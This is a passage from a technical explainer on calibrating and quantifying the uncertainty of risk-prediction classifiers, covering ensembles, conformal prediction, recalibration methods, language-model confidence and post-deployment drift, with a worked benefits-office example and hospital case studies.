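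An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often neural networks that start from different random weights. Their average serves as the prediction and their spread as a sign of uncertainty. The spread comes with no stated chance of containing the truth. Averaging does reduce error, but Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, notes that the classic proof assumes uncorrelated predictions, which are rare in practice. If each model's predictions have variance σ² and any two models have correlation ρ, the average of m models has variance

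σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Averaging ten models with uncorrelated predictions reduces the variance to a tenth of a single model's variance, σ². If the predictions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models reduces it only to 55% of σ², and adding more models can't bring it below half.

### What the interval adds to a decision

Riley and colleagues describe a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but the bootstrap distribution of his risk is skewed and has a mean of 4.7%, so the better choice for him is no biopsy. The mean is the right figure to compare with the threshold because the expected loss from each choice changes linearly with the probability.

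For the same reason, the width of the interval doesn't affect which choice is better once the mean is known, but it does affect whether to find out more before choosing. Suppose the true rate for claims like our claimant's is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. At the average of 30%, checking has an expected cost of 70 and leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of 90, so the office should check. If it could first learn the true rate, it would leave the claim alone at 20% and check it at 40%, and the expected cost would be 60 in both cases. Learning the rate is therefore worth up to 10 per claim. If the two possible rates were 28% and 32%, it would be worth nothing, because the office would check either way.

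### Good models that disagree about the same person

The bootstrap varies the data but keeps one team's modelling choices fixed. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, also varied the choices. They predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant for 100 patients in Leuven, using the same six predictors throughout. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing data, and three hospitals as the source of training data. They trained a model on each of 100 samples for each of the 594 combinations, which produced 59,400 models.

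The table shows the average width of the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's predictions. It also shows the average share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk was above 10%, a common threshold in this field.

| Training patients | Width, resampling only | Disagreeing, resampling only | Width, all variations | Disagreeing, all variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
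| 400 | 22 points | 6% | 46 points | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 2% | 41 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 1% | 39 points | 11% |

With 10,000 training patients, the bootstrap interval typically spanned 4 points, but other defensible choices could have moved the prediction by far more. A developer who reported only that interval would therefore understate the uncertainty. More data hardly reduced the variation due to those other choices.

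Not all of the 59,400 models were good, though. Their AUCs averaged 0.93 but went as low as 0.83 with the largest samples, and some models were worse than using no model. Some had also been trained on patients in Rome or Malmö. The models that a careful hospital in Leuven would consider would therefore disagree by less than 39 points. But every model used the same six predictors, and models from teams that chose their own would probably disagree more.

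Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, ran a stricter test on medical images. For each of 20 combinations of dataset and network design, they trained a group of 50 models that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The accuracy of 998 of the 1,000 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best model in their group. The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

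These figures count an image even if only one model in 50 differs from the rest. For breast ultrasound, measured accuracy also varied by up to 16 percentage points among models of the same design, so the models were "indistinguishable" partly because there were so few test images. Still, a hospital choosing among these models would have had no sound statistical reason to prefer one, and its choice would have changed the diagnosis for some patients.

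Models show similar disagreement when they predict people's behaviour. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of comparably accurate models whose prediction for that person is in the minority. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. Using COMPAS data, they trained 500 decision trees and found that 48% of people received at least one conflicting prediction. An exhaustive search that found over 2 million such trees raised the figure only to 52%, so a few hundred varied models revealed most of the conflict.

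The models need to differ in their training data as well as their settings. In an artificial test by Frohnapfel and colleagues, half the cases were impossible to classify better than by chance. Ten thousand models trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed about many of these cases, while 200 models trained on resampled data showed much more disagreement. The definition of "comparable" also matters. This test and another on employment data counted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best as comparable, but few agencies would accept a model that much less accurate as a substitute.

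*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that predictions vary most near the decision boundary and that the variation falls disproportionately on minority groups. A conflict near the boundary may matter little to the office. If one model scores a claim at 24% and another at 26%, they disagree about whether to inspect it, but the wrong choice would cost the office only about 4 on average. But the claimant faces either a full inspection or none. If the models score her claim at 10% and 45%, the disagreement is a real problem for the office too, and it can check a sample of similar claims to find out which model is wrong, as in Roth and colleagues' procedure.

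### Split conformal prediction

A different approach leaves the score alone and gives a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the true one with a stated frequency. Riley and colleagues mention conformal prediction, the best-known way to build such sets, as an emerging method. The "split" version sets aside some cases with known outcomes, which play no part in training. Suppose the office sets aside 99 claims and wants its sets to contain the true label 90% of the time:

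1. For each of the 99 claims, take the probability the classifier gave to the label that turned out to be true, and subtract it from 1. A claim that scored 20% and contained an overpayment gets 0.80. If it was sound, it gets 0.20.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest. The rank is 90% of 99 + 1, rounded up if necessary. Suppose the value is 0.75.
3. For a new claim, keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

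A claim that scores 0.30 has a probability of 0.30 for "overpayment" and 0.70 for "no overpayment", so its set contains both labels. A claim that scores 0.10 gets only "no overpayment", and one that scores 0.80 gets only "overpayment". The cut-off of 0.25 comes from the 99 claims and matches the office's 25% threshold only by coincidence.

A new claim's set is guaranteed to have at least a 90% chance of containing its true label if the new claim and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. When we rank all 100 by value, the new claim is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its set contains the true label when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%, or possibly more if values tie.

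The argument holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate. A poor classifier usually just produces more sets with both labels. But the claims must be exchangeable. A random sample from the same year's claims meets this condition, but files that inspectors opened on suspicion do not. A change in the claims over time can also violate it. The 90% is an average over possible batches of 99 claims. For any one batch, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, or by about one point with 999 claims.

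Coverage can also differ greatly between kinds of claim. Suppose the office applies the method to its original four-score classifier, using all 10,000 checked claims, and the next year's claims follow the same pattern. The cut-off is then 0.40. Claims that score 40% get both labels, and all others get only "no overpayment". The sets contain the true label for 9,200 claims, or 92%, which is more than the office asked for. But coverage is 95% for employees and only 81% for the self-employed. The sets contain the true label for every claim without an overpayment, but for only 200 of the 1,000 claims with one.

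The office can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group or each label, if it has enough cases. With a separate 90% target for each label, every set contains "overpayment". Of the 10,000 sets, 9,500 contain both labels, because this classifier can't rule out overpayment for many claims and still meet the 90% target for overpayments. The other 500 sets, for claims that score 40%, contain only "overpayment", though 60% of those claims are sound. A label can therefore be the only one in a set without being probable.

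For a choice between two actions with known costs, a calibrated probability is more useful to the office than a set. Sets are more useful when there are many labels, for example if they narrow 20 possible diagnoses to three. They don't solve the problem of the foster carers, because with a single cut-off, everyone who scores 30% gets the same set, whether the office has seen thousands of similar claims or only three.

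### Sending uncertain cases to a person

An agency can let a classifier abstain from making a recommendation on some cases and have a person decide them. Each measure of uncertainty can be used to choose these cases. The office could refer claims whose interval includes the threshold, whose conflict ratio is high or whose prediction set contains both labels. Barreñada and colleagues suggest abstaining when the effective sample size is below 10, as a first step, since this measure covers only the uncertainty from limited data. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight when comparable models conflict.

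To decide how many cases to refer, an analyst sorts cases with known outcomes from most to least uncertain, removes them in that order, and plots the error rate among the remaining cases against the share removed. The curve falls if the measure of uncertainty is useful, whereas removing cases at random would leave it flat.

Suppose the office's four-score classifier recommends an inspection for every claim it scores above 25%, and caseworkers can read some files before the recommendation takes effect. The office sends claims to the caseworkers in order, starting with those where the recommendation is most likely to be wrong.

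| Scores referred | Share of claims referred | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,500 | 15.0% |
| 30% | 10% | 800 | 8.9% |
| 30% and 40% | 15% | 500 | 5.9% |
| 10%, 30% and 40% | 30% | 350 | 5.0% |

The curve drops steeply until the office refers 15% of claims, then nearly flattens. If caseworkers read another 1,500 files, the error rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

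The plot leaves out what happens to the referred claims. Without caseworkers, the classifier would be wrong about 1,000 of the 1,500 claims in the first two groups. If the caseworkers are wrong about 300 of them, total errors fall from 1,500 to 800. If they are wrong about 1,000, the total stays at 1,500, but the curve looks just as good. The analyst should also plot the total error, including the caseworkers' mistakes, and weight each mistake by how serious it is.

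Averages can again hide a higher error rate in one group. When the office refers 15% of all claims, it refers 32% of claims from the self-employed and 11% of those from employees. Among the remaining claims, the error rate is still 14.5% for the self-employed and 4.3% for employees. The classifier underestimates the risk of self-employed claimants with low scores, so it classes them as clear cases and the office never refers them.

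Disagreement between models similarly misses some errors. Lockfisch and colleagues found that abstaining when an ensemble lacked consensus improved both accuracy and stability on the remaining images. But all 50 models misclassified some images in the same way, and no rule based on disagreement can detect those errors. Better models helped in two of the five datasets. On retinal scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and increased the share of images with full agreement by about ten percentage points.

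### The dispute over intervals for individuals

A court should not use an instrument that is too uncertain about everyone. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that two common tools for predicting violence had this problem. One was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the data used to build it, 41 of the 116 people in the fifth category (35%) committed another violent act. Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that the results were virtually meaningless for individuals.

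According to *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015), the argument persuaded many psychologists and psychiatrists, two of whom advised colleagues not to report estimates of individual risk.

Imrey and Dawid (2015) showed in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that the individual intervals were a mistake. Hart, Michie and Cooke had taken a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, kept the proportion at 35% and set the number of people to one. One person either reoffends or doesn't, so a sample of one can't produce a proportion of 35%. The formula also still estimates the rate for the group, whatever the sample size.

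Imrey and Dawid go further and argue that no formula could have worked with these data. In one hypothetical population, everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending. In another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, that only one does is 48%, and that neither does is 16%. The two populations also give identical probabilities for samples of any other size, so no one can tell from records with one outcome per person how much risk varies within a group. Repeated outcomes for each person could show this. A doctor can estimate one patient's risk of a migraine from months of records, but a court can't release the same prisoner many times to estimate the risk of reoffending.

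The group's interval, by contrast, shrinks with more data. It runs from 8% to 21% if 13% of 107 people reoffend, and from 12.8% to 13.2% if 13% of 100,000 do. Imrey and Dawid also narrow the interval for the fifth category to between 27% and 35% by assuming that risk rises steadily from one category to the next. The narrower interval depends on that assumption, and the observed 35% is at its upper edge.

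Mossman replies with an example of what a probability is for. Two sisters bet on whether a penny drawn from a jar came from the Denver mint, with jars that match the guide's nine categories. A ticket pays a dollar if it did. After many draws, each sister's fair price for a ticket on the next penny is her best estimate of the share of Denver pennies in the jar. She needs that estimate even though she can't predict the next penny, and she can name a price while still uncertain about the share. Similarly, a judge who must decide today whether to release someone has to act on some estimate of risk.

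Several criticisms still hold. Some groups were small, and although all nine people in the guide's top category reoffended, the interval for that group runs from 70% to 100%. Imrey and Dawid accept that two instruments can classify the same person differently with no objective reason to prefer either. The ovarian tumour models show how large such differences can be. Imrey and Dawid also accept that an instrument may not suit a new community or may become outdated, and that a court may object to judging someone by a group's record.

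Their main defence is that courts can reduce violence by acting on differences between groups, even if nobody can tell which individuals account for the reduction. Barreñada and colleagues similarly hold that a model's benefit to patients as a whole is enough to justify using it. This argument supports using the instrument, but it doesn't establish how much weight a judge should give it in one person's case.

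An expert witness can still tell a court that 35% of the people in this category committed another violent act, and that the true rate for the category is probably between 27% and 44%. The expert can add that another instrument might put the man being assessed in a different group. The data don't support giving any range for his own risk, such as 3% to 91%.

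## Correcting miscalibrated scores

An agency can often repair miscalibrated scores without changing the classifier. Recalibration adjusts each score with a formula fitted to recent cases with known outcomes. A formula with one adjustable number needs few cases but corrects only a simple error. A flexible formula can follow any calibration curve, including bends due to chance.

The benefits office's newer classifier overpredicted in all five score groups. The table shows how three corrections would change each group's mean score.

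| Original score | Observed share | Shifted intercept | New intercept and slope | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 22% | 19.4% | 19.7% | 22% |
| 50% | 36% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 36% |
| 70% | 52% | 56.7% | 52.2% | 52% |
| 90% | 70% | 83.5% | 78.3% | 70% |

All three corrections lower the scores of the 2,000 claims at 30% to below the 25% threshold, so the office would stop losing 24,000 on them. On these claims, shifting the intercept removes 88% of the calibration part of the Brier score, and adjusting the slope as well removes 95%.

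### Shifting the intercept

The smallest correction adds the same number to every score's log-odds:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the original score and q is the corrected score. For the office, the calibration intercept a is −0.58, so the correction multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 0.56. It doesn't change the ranking or the AUC, and it doesn't fix any error in the spread of the scores.

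Estimating a shift takes little data. With 200 randomly chosen claims, about 33 of them containing an overpayment, the 95% interval for the shift *a* would run from about −1.01 to −0.15, so the office could tell that its scores were too high. But the interval for the slope would run from 0.57 to 1.20, so the office couldn't tell whether the scores were also too spread out.

If the base rate has changed, the office may be able to calculate the shift without fitting anything. Bayes' rule splits the odds of an overpayment, given the inputs x, into two factors:

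P(Y = 1 | x)/P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1)/P(x | Y = 0)] × [π/(1 − π)]

π is the base rate. The factor before it measures how much more common these inputs are among claims with an overpayment than among sound ones. If that factor stays the same while the base rate moves from π to π′, then

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If the base rate for the calibrated four-score classifier rises from 10% to 20%, the base-rate odds go from 0.111 to 0.25, so the correction multiplies every claim's odds by 2.25. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which become 0.96, and the corrected score is 0.96/1.96 = 0.49.

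Counting claims gives the same answer. Of the original 1,000 claims with an overpayment, 30% scored 0.30, as did 7.8% of the 9,000 sound claims. If 2,000 of next year's 10,000 claims contain an overpayment and these percentages hold, 600 claims with an overpayment and 622 sound ones will score 0.30, so 49% of the claims with that score will contain an overpayment. The office should now check every claim with an uncorrected score above about 0.13.

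The correction assumes that the class proportions have changed but that cases within each class look as they did before. This is plausible for an illness that becomes more common in winter but causes the same symptoms. It fails if the base rate rises because more claims come from the kinds of people who already scored high. A score of 0.30 then still means 30%, and correcting it to 49% would create an error. The average uncorrected score helps to distinguish the two situations. It would rise from 10% to only about 11% in the first, but to 20%, the new base rate, in the second.

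Developers sometimes change the base rate in the training data on purpose. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicted which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, would develop serious aneurysms of the heart's arteries. Only 39 of the 1,635 children in the training data did. To give the model more examples of the outcome, the researchers generated artificial cases until 49% of the training set had it. The resulting scores were far too high, with an O/E ratio of 0.054. By the formula, the odds should be divided by about 39, which turns a score of 50% into 2.5%. The researchers instead fitted the shift to validation data, which brought the ratio to 1.00 and left the slope at 0.94.

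### Adjusting the spread

Logistic recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, b. It replaces each score with the fitted value from the regression that measures the calibration slope. For the office, a is −0.66 and b is 0.88. The ranking doesn't change as long as b is positive. Mishra and colleagues trace the method to a 1958 proposal by the statistician David Cox. Machine learning researchers call it Platt scaling, after a 1999 paper that applied it to the raw outputs of support vector machines, a kind of classifier whose scores aren't probabilities.

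Some software applies Platt's formula directly to scores between 0 and 1 instead of to their log-odds. Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Random forest calibration*, point out that this version can't leave a score unchanged, so it distorts scores that were already right. They also describe beta calibration, which avoids the problem and fits three numbers:

q/(1 − q) = e^c × p^a/(1 − p)^b

If a and b are equal, this is logistic recalibration. If they differ, the curve can bend differently at low and high scores.

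Temperature scaling is designed for classifiers with many categories. The classifier produces a raw output z for each category, and the method divides them all by one number, the temperature T, before converting them to probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The top category stays the same, so accuracy does too. With more than two categories, however, the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence.

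With two categories, temperature scaling is logistic recalibration without an intercept, so a score of 50% always stays at 50%. This method would therefore not help the office, where only 36% of the claims scored at 50% contain an overpayment. The best-fitting temperature, about 0.89, would raise the top group's score from 90% to 92%, although only 70% of those claims contain an overpayment, and the office would go on checking the claims scored at 30%.

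### Isotonic regression and refitting

Isotonic regression, the stepped curve described earlier, can also correct scores by replacing each one with the observed frequency for its step. It never reverses the order of two claims, but it loses some of the ranking because all claims on the same step get the same score. It can also overfit badly at the ends. If none of the 150 lowest-scoring claims in the sample contains an overpayment, all future claims in that range get a probability of zero, though the true rate could well be 1%. A single overpayment among those future claims makes the log loss infinite, which is why isotonic regression did very badly on that measure in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025).

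Venn–Abers calibration reduces this risk. It runs isotonic regression twice for each new claim, once as if the claim were sound and once as if it contained an overpayment. The two results are a lower and an upper probability, which a formula combines into one score. If there are few similar claims, the two probabilities are far apart, and the combined score moves away from 0 or 1.

None of these methods can separate claims to which the classifier gives the same score. If rent no longer predicts overpayments, for example, the office has to refit the classifier, which changes the ranking of claims and needs the most data. A logistic regression with 40 inputs has 41 numbers to estimate, and a sample of 200 claims would contain fewer than one overpayment for each of those numbers.

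Changing how a model is built can also make recalibration unnecessary. Shaker and Hüllermeier studied random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and found that a well-tuned forest matched or beat the recalibration methods they tried. Tree depth mattered most. For neural networks, the evidence on training methods is more disputed. In *h-calibration*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) list negative reports on many techniques that discourage confident predictions during training, and note that retraining is expensive and can reduce accuracy.

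### Which classifiers need correcting

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities in two-category tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was no longer true of the larger networks of the time. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories was much more confident than accurate, with an ECE of 16.5%.

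Guo and colleagues trace miscalibration to log loss, the measure that training minimizes. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its log loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their experiments, log loss on new images got worse late in training even though the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, because the network's probability estimates were getting worse.

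Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that recombines the outputs for all 100 categories, raised the network's ECE to 25.5%. Matrix scaling had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images.

Those networks were overconfident, but not all neural networks are. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models tended to be underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images in a standard test correctly and had an ECE of 0.094. An older model was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older model's to 0.021.

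Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted to clean images can worsen calibration on images with noise, blur or other damage. As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which partly cancelled the newer models' underconfidence. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so on the most damaged images it increased the ECE of the EVA model by 0.034. A hospital that recalibrates on clean scans could therefore make its scores less reliable for scans from a faulty machine.

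Correcting scores helps less with tables of data, which most public agencies work with, than with images. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranked the methods, and the option of leaving scores uncorrected, by how often each beat the others on the Brier score. When older kinds of model sorted tabular data into two categories, the uncorrected scores won about half their comparisons and the best correction won only about 60%. For image models, the uncorrected scores won fewer than 20% and the best correction won more than 80%, although that result comes from only 13 experiments.

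In the two-category tests, the best methods were beta calibration, Platt scaling on log-odds, and a version of Platt scaling with an added squared term. Platt scaling on the raw probabilities and methods that sort scores into bins both made the older tabular models worse, although the binning methods looked good on binned ECE. An agency that chose its correction by ECE could therefore end up with less accurate probabilities.

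In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) are more pessimistic about strong models. They applied five methods to 21 kinds of classifier. Beta calibration improved log loss in 67% of cases, Venn–Abers in 63% and Platt scaling in 50%, but some of the best classifiers seldom gained anything. However, Manokhin and Grønhaug held out part of the training data for recalibration, so the corrected models had learned from fewer examples, which may explain some of the harm. Berta and colleagues used predictions on validation data that already existed, and found consistent gains for advanced models on tables from the same collection. An agency with plenty of checked cases can expect results closer to those of Berta and colleagues.

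Mishra and colleagues suggest a way to check in advance whether recalibration could improve decisions. An analyst keeps the costs fixed and plots the net benefit of every possible cut-off on the original scores. The peak is the highest net benefit that recalibration could achieve. If the current net benefit is within one standard error of the peak, recalibration can add little.

### Language models as classifiers

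A large language model can act as a classifier if staff ask it a question with fixed answers, such as whether a claimant's letter reports a change in earnings. There are three common ways to get a score from it:

- **Token probabilities.** The model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Not every provider discloses these numbers.
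- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model how sure it is, for example as a percentage. This works with any model.
- **Agreement.** Staff ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree. Each repetition adds to the cost, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals aren't interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the signals on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and found none reliable alone. On 50 hard science questions, agreement tracked correctness best, but stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, all these differences could be due to chance.

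Stated confidence has improved in the strongest models. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 19 general language models with Jev, a specialized model that returns a probability for each label. Three of Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest median ECE: 0.066 for Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5. Jev's was 0.157, and the other 16 language models had higher values. A buyer still can't infer calibration from accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a baseline of random guessing with calibrated confidence.

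The confidence that smaller models state often gives almost no information about their errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) asked three larger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to find errors that the researchers had inserted into reports on cancer scans. More than 99% of the confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, though even the best model averaged only 84% accuracy across erroneous and sound reports. Recalibration can replace a "5" with the frequency at which such answers are right, but every "5" still gets the same value. A model with 15 million parameters, trained on the hospital's own reports, reached 94% accuracy and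 was better calibrated.

Developers usually train language models further on human preferences, rewarding responses that people rate highly. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that this can substantially change the probabilities a model assigns, and therefore its confidence. People's ratings needn't match how often the model is right. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make overconfidence worse. Such training may harm the calibration of token probabilities more than that of stated confidence, which is sometimes better calibrated afterward.

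A correction fitted to one task carries over only partly to others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes extra training that improves a model's confidence estimates. In one test, the final answer was the majority answer from several attempts, and its confidence was the average stated in the attempts that gave it. The training reduced the ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on tasks like those used in training, and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. The ECE on unfamiliar tasks after training was therefore still higher than the ECE on familiar tasks before it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also describes temperature scaling as insufficient for the shifts common in language tasks.

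Even a change in the prompt's wording can invalidate a correction. When Warr and colleagues reversed the order of the two possible answers in the prompt, Google's Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 71% of sound reports, up from 16%. An office that uses a language model should therefore fit and test its correction on its own documents, with the exact prompt and model version that staff will use, and repeat the test if either changes.

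### Errors of procedure

Fitting an intercept makes the expected number of outcomes equal the observed number, so the O/E on the cases used to fit it is always 1, even if the correction is worthless elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues appear to have fitted and tested their shift on the same children, only 16 of whom had serious aneurysms, so their ratio of 1.00 is no evidence that the correction works. Its 95% interval, from 0.50 to 2.00, better reflects their uncertainty. The Brier score fell from 0.201 to 0.022, but predicting the base rate of 2.3% for every child would have given about the same score. They fitted a new shift for patients at another hospital, so their results don't show how well the first one would have worked there.

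The classifier's own training data are no better for this purpose, because a classifier is usually more accurate and more confident on cases it has already seen. The office could avoid both errors as follows:

1. Collect scores and outcomes for claims that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Divide the claims at random into five parts.
3. Fit the correction to four parts, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until every claim has a corrected score.
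4. Compare the Brier score, calibration curve and net benefit of the corrected and original scores.
5. If the correction helps, fit it again to all the claims and use that version.

If the office uses a random forest, it doesn't have to set aside claims for calibration. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the claims, so the office can score each claim using only the trees that weren't trained on it. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite experiments in which this generally worked better than using a separate calibration set.

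A correction can also make scores right on average but leave them wrong for particular groups. When the four-score classifier gave a score of 30%, the observed share was 20% for employees and 45% for the self-employed. Any correction that uses only the score would leave the 30% unchanged for both groups, because the overall curve is already on the diagonal.

A separate intercept for each group would help by lowering employees' log-odds by about 0.38 and raising those of the self-employed by about 0.80. Employees scored at 30% would move to 23%, and the office would stop making the checks that lost it 12,000. But self-employed claimants scored at 10% would move only to 20%, still below the threshold, although 26% of these claims contain an overpayment. To correct this, the office would need a more flexible curve for the self-employed or the cell-by-cell corrections of multicalibration, and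 enough checked claims from self-employed people to fit either one.

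## How calibration drifts after deployment and how to monitor it

A correction fitted to last year's claims works only while new claims resemble the old ones. Drift is a change over time in the cases, the base rate, or the relation between inputs and outcomes. A change in how people or machines record the inputs can have the same effects. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by Britain's medicines regulator. It defines types of drift by comparing probabilities in two periods. The table applies similar definitions to the benefits office, with X for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

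| What changes | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases | P(X) changes | More self-employed people claim |
| Base rate | P(Y) changes | Overpayments become rarer |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | P(Y given X) changes | Employers start reporting pay directly, so employees' claims contain fewer errors |
| Recording of inputs | The same facts produce a different X | A new form asks for weekly instead of monthly earnings |

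These changes often happen together. Vaccination against COVID-19, for example, made the disease rarer and also changed an infected person's chance of dying.

### Why the AUC can stay steady

The office's four-score classifier has an AUC of 0.73, and its 1,500 checks gain the office 50,000. Suppose twice as many self-employed people claim and nothing else changes. They now make up more of every score group, and because the classifier has always underestimated their risk, the observed share among claims scored at 30% rises to 34%. If the scores had been calibrated separately for employees and the self-employed, they would have stayed calibrated, and only the number of claims above the threshold would have changed.

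Now suppose the base rate halves to 5%, but claims with an overpayment and sound claims each look the same as before. By the base-rate correction from the previous section, a score of 30% now means a 17% chance of an overpayment, and a score of 40% means 24%. Both are below the 25% threshold, so the office should check nobody. If it keeps using the old scores, it loses about 31,000. The AUC is still exactly 0.73, because it depends on how the two kinds of claim score, not on how many there are of each.

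A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can raise the AUC. If direct reporting by employers halves the overpayment rate among employees at every score, only 24% of the claims scored at 30% contain an overpayment, and checking them loses money. The AUC rises to 0.74, because a larger share of the remaining overpayments are among the self-employed, who tend to score higher. Other changes of this type lower the AUC. For example, if rent no longer predicted overpayments, a classifier that relied on it would rank claims less accurately.

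Changes in how data are recorded can be abrupt. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system that began recalling three times as many women after a software update to the mammography scanner, although nobody had changed the AI model. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, cite nine real examples in which a new way of measuring an input caused miscalibration. Even a more accurate measurement can make predictions worse if the developers built the model using the less accurate one.

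### Evidence from hospitals

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed 317,292 operations performed in England and Wales between 2001 and 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% as patients got older and simple bypass operations became a smaller share of the total. But the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The number of deaths was about three quarters of the number predicted at the start, and little more than a third by the end. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

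The mix of patients alone can't explain this, because riskier patients should have meant more deaths. A patient with the same recorded risk factors had become less likely to die. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let the model's weights change over time in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, and the intercept fell steadily. The weight for urgent surgery stayed fairly stable, but surgery on the thoracic aorta carried less risk than in the original model. Shifting the intercept would therefore have corrected only part of the error.

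EuroSCORE II appeared 13 years after the original EuroSCORE. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* tested it on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands and found that it consistently overestimated mortality. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods. Some of this error may have been there from the start, since the model was new to these hospitals.

Changing the type of algorithm doesn't prevent calibration drift. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Davis and colleagues of kidney injury among patients in American veterans' hospitals. They trained logistic regressions, random forests, neural networks and other models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUCs stayed around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the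 risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

The veterans' health service also scores more than 5 million people for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated these scores for 2016 to 2020. The AUC was stable, but the scores became miscalibrated in the highest risk groups. Of the 10% of patients with the highest scores, 18.3% went into hospital or died within 90 days at the start of this period, and 14.3% did at the end. They estimate that this drift added 18,288 false positives.

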